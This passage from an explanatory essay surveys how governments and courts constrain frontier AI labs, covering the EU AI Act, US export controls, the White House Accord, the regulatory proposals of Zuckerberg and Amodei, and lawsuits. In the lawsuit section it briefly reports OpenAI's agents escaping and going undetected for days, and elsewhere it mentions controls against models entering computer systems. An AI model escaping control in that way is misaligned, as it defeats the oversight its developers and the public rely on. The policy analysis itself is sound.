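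Open models get a partial exemption. If a developer publishes the weights and lets anyone use, change and share the model, it doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation, but it still needs the copyright policy and the data summary. Muse Glimmer's Apache licence meets the licensing condition, but Muse Spark Open's licence probably doesn't, because it restricts commercial use. The exemption doesn't apply to models that pose systemic risk.

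A rough estimate shows how close Muse Spark Open may be to the threshold:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × number of training tokens

The model uses 42 billion parameters per token, so its training would reach 10²⁵ operations after about 40 trillion tokens. Meta could plausibly have used that many for a leading model, especially counting later training. Reaching 10²⁶ operations would take about 400 trillion tokens. Europe might therefore require a full safety assessment from Meta for a model trained with too little computation to count as a frontier model in California.

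In July 2025, the EU published a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply with the AI Act. Meta refused to sign it, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. xAI signed the chapter on safety and security but not those on transparency and copyright, and called the copyright provisions overreach. SSI is not listed as a signatory, and it had no model on the market.

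Refusing to sign doesn't exempt anyone from the Act. Meta has to prove in some other way that it complies, and xAI has to do the same for the chapters it rejected. Since August 2026, the Commission has had the power to fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum for Meta would be about $7 billion based on its advertising revenue alone, so Europe can threaten Meta far more effectively than California can. The maximum for SSI would be €15 million.

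### Early access and export controls

The US federal government exercises power over AI companies mostly through pressure and national-security law. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary arrangement under which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it was not intended to create a licence.

The White House discussed a draft evaluation framework with Meta and other companies on 4 August but had no plans to publish it, according to Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that smaller laboratories objected to the secrecy. Some confidentiality is reasonable, since a published list of tests would help developers train models to pass them. But secrecy also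 prevents outsiders from knowing what the government looks for or whether it treats every company alike.

Events in June also made the arrangement look less voluntary. Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to other countries, and sometimes to foreigners inside the United States. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used them to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice. A company may still refuse to give early access, but it now knows that officials can use export controls against a release they dislike.

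Export controls don't depend on revenue, so they could also apply to SSI, which has offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. If the government classified SSI's technology as sensitive, SSI might need permission to send model weights to its staff in Israel. Officials would first have to know what SSI had built, and SSI has no general duty to tell them.

### Recalling hosted models and published weights

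Anthropic could obey the order because customers used the withdrawn models through services it could switch off. It could restore access nineteen days later for the same reason. A similar order covering Grok or Meta's Muse agent would work the same way.

The government couldn't recall Muse Spark Open so easily. It could order Meta to remove the files and American hosting companies to stop running the model. That would have some effect, because the model is too large for most people's computers, but copies would remain on private machines and foreign servers. If 20,000 people had downloaded the model and 99 per cent of them deleted it, the other 200 could still supply everyone else. A small model like Glimmer would be even harder to suppress, since it runs on a gaming graphics card.

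American export rules also generally exempt technology that is already published. The European Commission can order a provider to recall a dangerous model, but the provider can't recover copies that people have downloaded. An inspection before release is the last that can prevent an open-weight model from spreading. Thirty days may be enough to test for known dangers, but downloaders could spend years finding ways to retrain the model.

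### The White House Accord

*Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. SSI did not sign, and Nvidia's signature doesn't bind it, even though Nvidia is an investor in SSI and supplies its chips.

The Accord is a set of voluntary promises about internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). In December, the White House announced deadlines for keeping them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor, and announce how it will keep its models from getting into computer systems in unexpected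 ways. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for its internal controls. The companies will "aim" to have an independent committee of the board review compliance by then.

These audits would begin at least a year before Illinois's. They also address a more likely failure than the state laws do, because a company would have to watch for break-ins even if they injured nobody. But a company that misses a deadline would break a promise, not a law. The board review may also be weakest where it matters most, since SpaceX's committee would be reviewing the safety controls of a man it can't dismiss.

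The White House was considering whether to make the Accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. A binding version that covered only the six signatories would still leave out SSI.

### Unfinished models or compulsory waits

Zuckerberg and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, have both proposed a larger role for government. In Meta's August essay, Zuckerberg suggests that leading laboratories lend the government engineers and give it checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. Officials could use these to find and repair weaknesses in important computer systems before the finished model is released to the public. He opposes a fixed review period because he thinks the United States could lose its lead.

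This could work better than a 30-day review. If training took six months, officials could see a dangerous skill emerge in the third month and have several months to prepare. But later training can add abilities that a checkpoint lacks, and each extra copy is another that could be stolen. Zuckerberg's plan also wouldn't give officials power to stop the release if they found a problem they couldn't repair in time.

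It is also hard to reconcile with his argument for a balance of power that favours individuals. He accepts that the government might have "some period of advantage" in using the most advanced systems. A president who wanted to misuse AI would then have those systems before the public, the courts or the opposition did. Sharing checkpoints with several independent institutions would reduce that danger.

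Amodei set out a stricter plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants laws that require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside laboratories, and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

The two proposals conflict less than they seem to. Zuckerberg mainly objects to delays in public release, while Amodei's waiting period restricts a company's internal use of a model. Meta could sell a new model during those 90 days if the model passed the required tests. Limiting internal use would also address the danger that worries Zuckerberg most.

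Amodei and Zuckerberg disagree more about competition. If algorithms improve 27-fold a year, a rival that ignores the waiting period becomes about 1.7 times as efficient in 60 days and 2.3 times in 90. If every American developer waits, none gains on the others, but a foreign one might. Amodei's plan needs either a comfortable American lead or an agreement with other countries. Zuckerberg's plan avoids that problem but relies on people being able to repair whatever damage a new model makes possible, which may not be possible with biological weapons.

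David Sacks, the White House adviser, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would serve the companies it was supposed to restrain. Established laboratories can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a newcomer can. But the waiting period would most hurt whichever company gains most from AI-assisted research, and METR's evidence suggests that Anthropic gains a great deal.

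Amodei's measure would change SSI more than any of the others if it covered laboratories without revenue. Evaluators could work inside SSI before it released anything, and the government could stop a training run. SSI would lose some secrecy but gain independent evidence for its claim that its safety work stays ahead of its capabilities.

### Lawsuits

Courts can act without a new law. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to halt development of the most advanced AI at Meta, SpaceX's AI business, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the escape of OpenAI's agents in July and alleges that OpenAI took days to discover it.

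The nonprofits rely on a California law against unlawful or unfair business practices. They object to five practices, including recursive self-improvement and developing superintelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). By mid-November, no court had ruled on the claims and no defendant had responded.

The case faces serious obstacles. No American statute bans building superintelligence, so the nonprofits must show that it breaks some other rule or is unfair enough for a judge to stop it. They must also show that the practices cost them money or property. Judges may be reluctant to settle national AI policy in a dispute over business practices. SSI isn't a defendant, so even a complete victory would leave it free to continue, although it has said more plainly than the others that superintelligence is its only goal.

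A group of AI users from two states has sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, alleging that they broke competition law by publicly agreeing to slow down, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. Because of the risk of such lawsuits, developers that want to slow down together might prefer a law that orders them to.

New Mexico's lawsuit is narrower and concerns harm that the state says has already happened. On 1 December, its attorney general sued Musk personally, along with xAI, X and SpaceX. The state alleges, but has not yet proved, that Grok made sexual images of real people, including children in New Mexico, without their consent, and that the companies ignored years of warnings (Vikram, 2026, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk and xAI over Grok child abuse images*).

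A case like this doesn't depend on a compute or revenue threshold, and New Mexico has already won large penalties against Meta over harm to children. If the state wins again, a judge could order changes to Grok that SpaceX's shareholders have no power to demand. SpaceX could apply them to every user at once because it hosts Grok. But a state can bring such a case only after people have been hurt, and if a laboratory keeps its system private, nobody outside may have enough evidence to sue.
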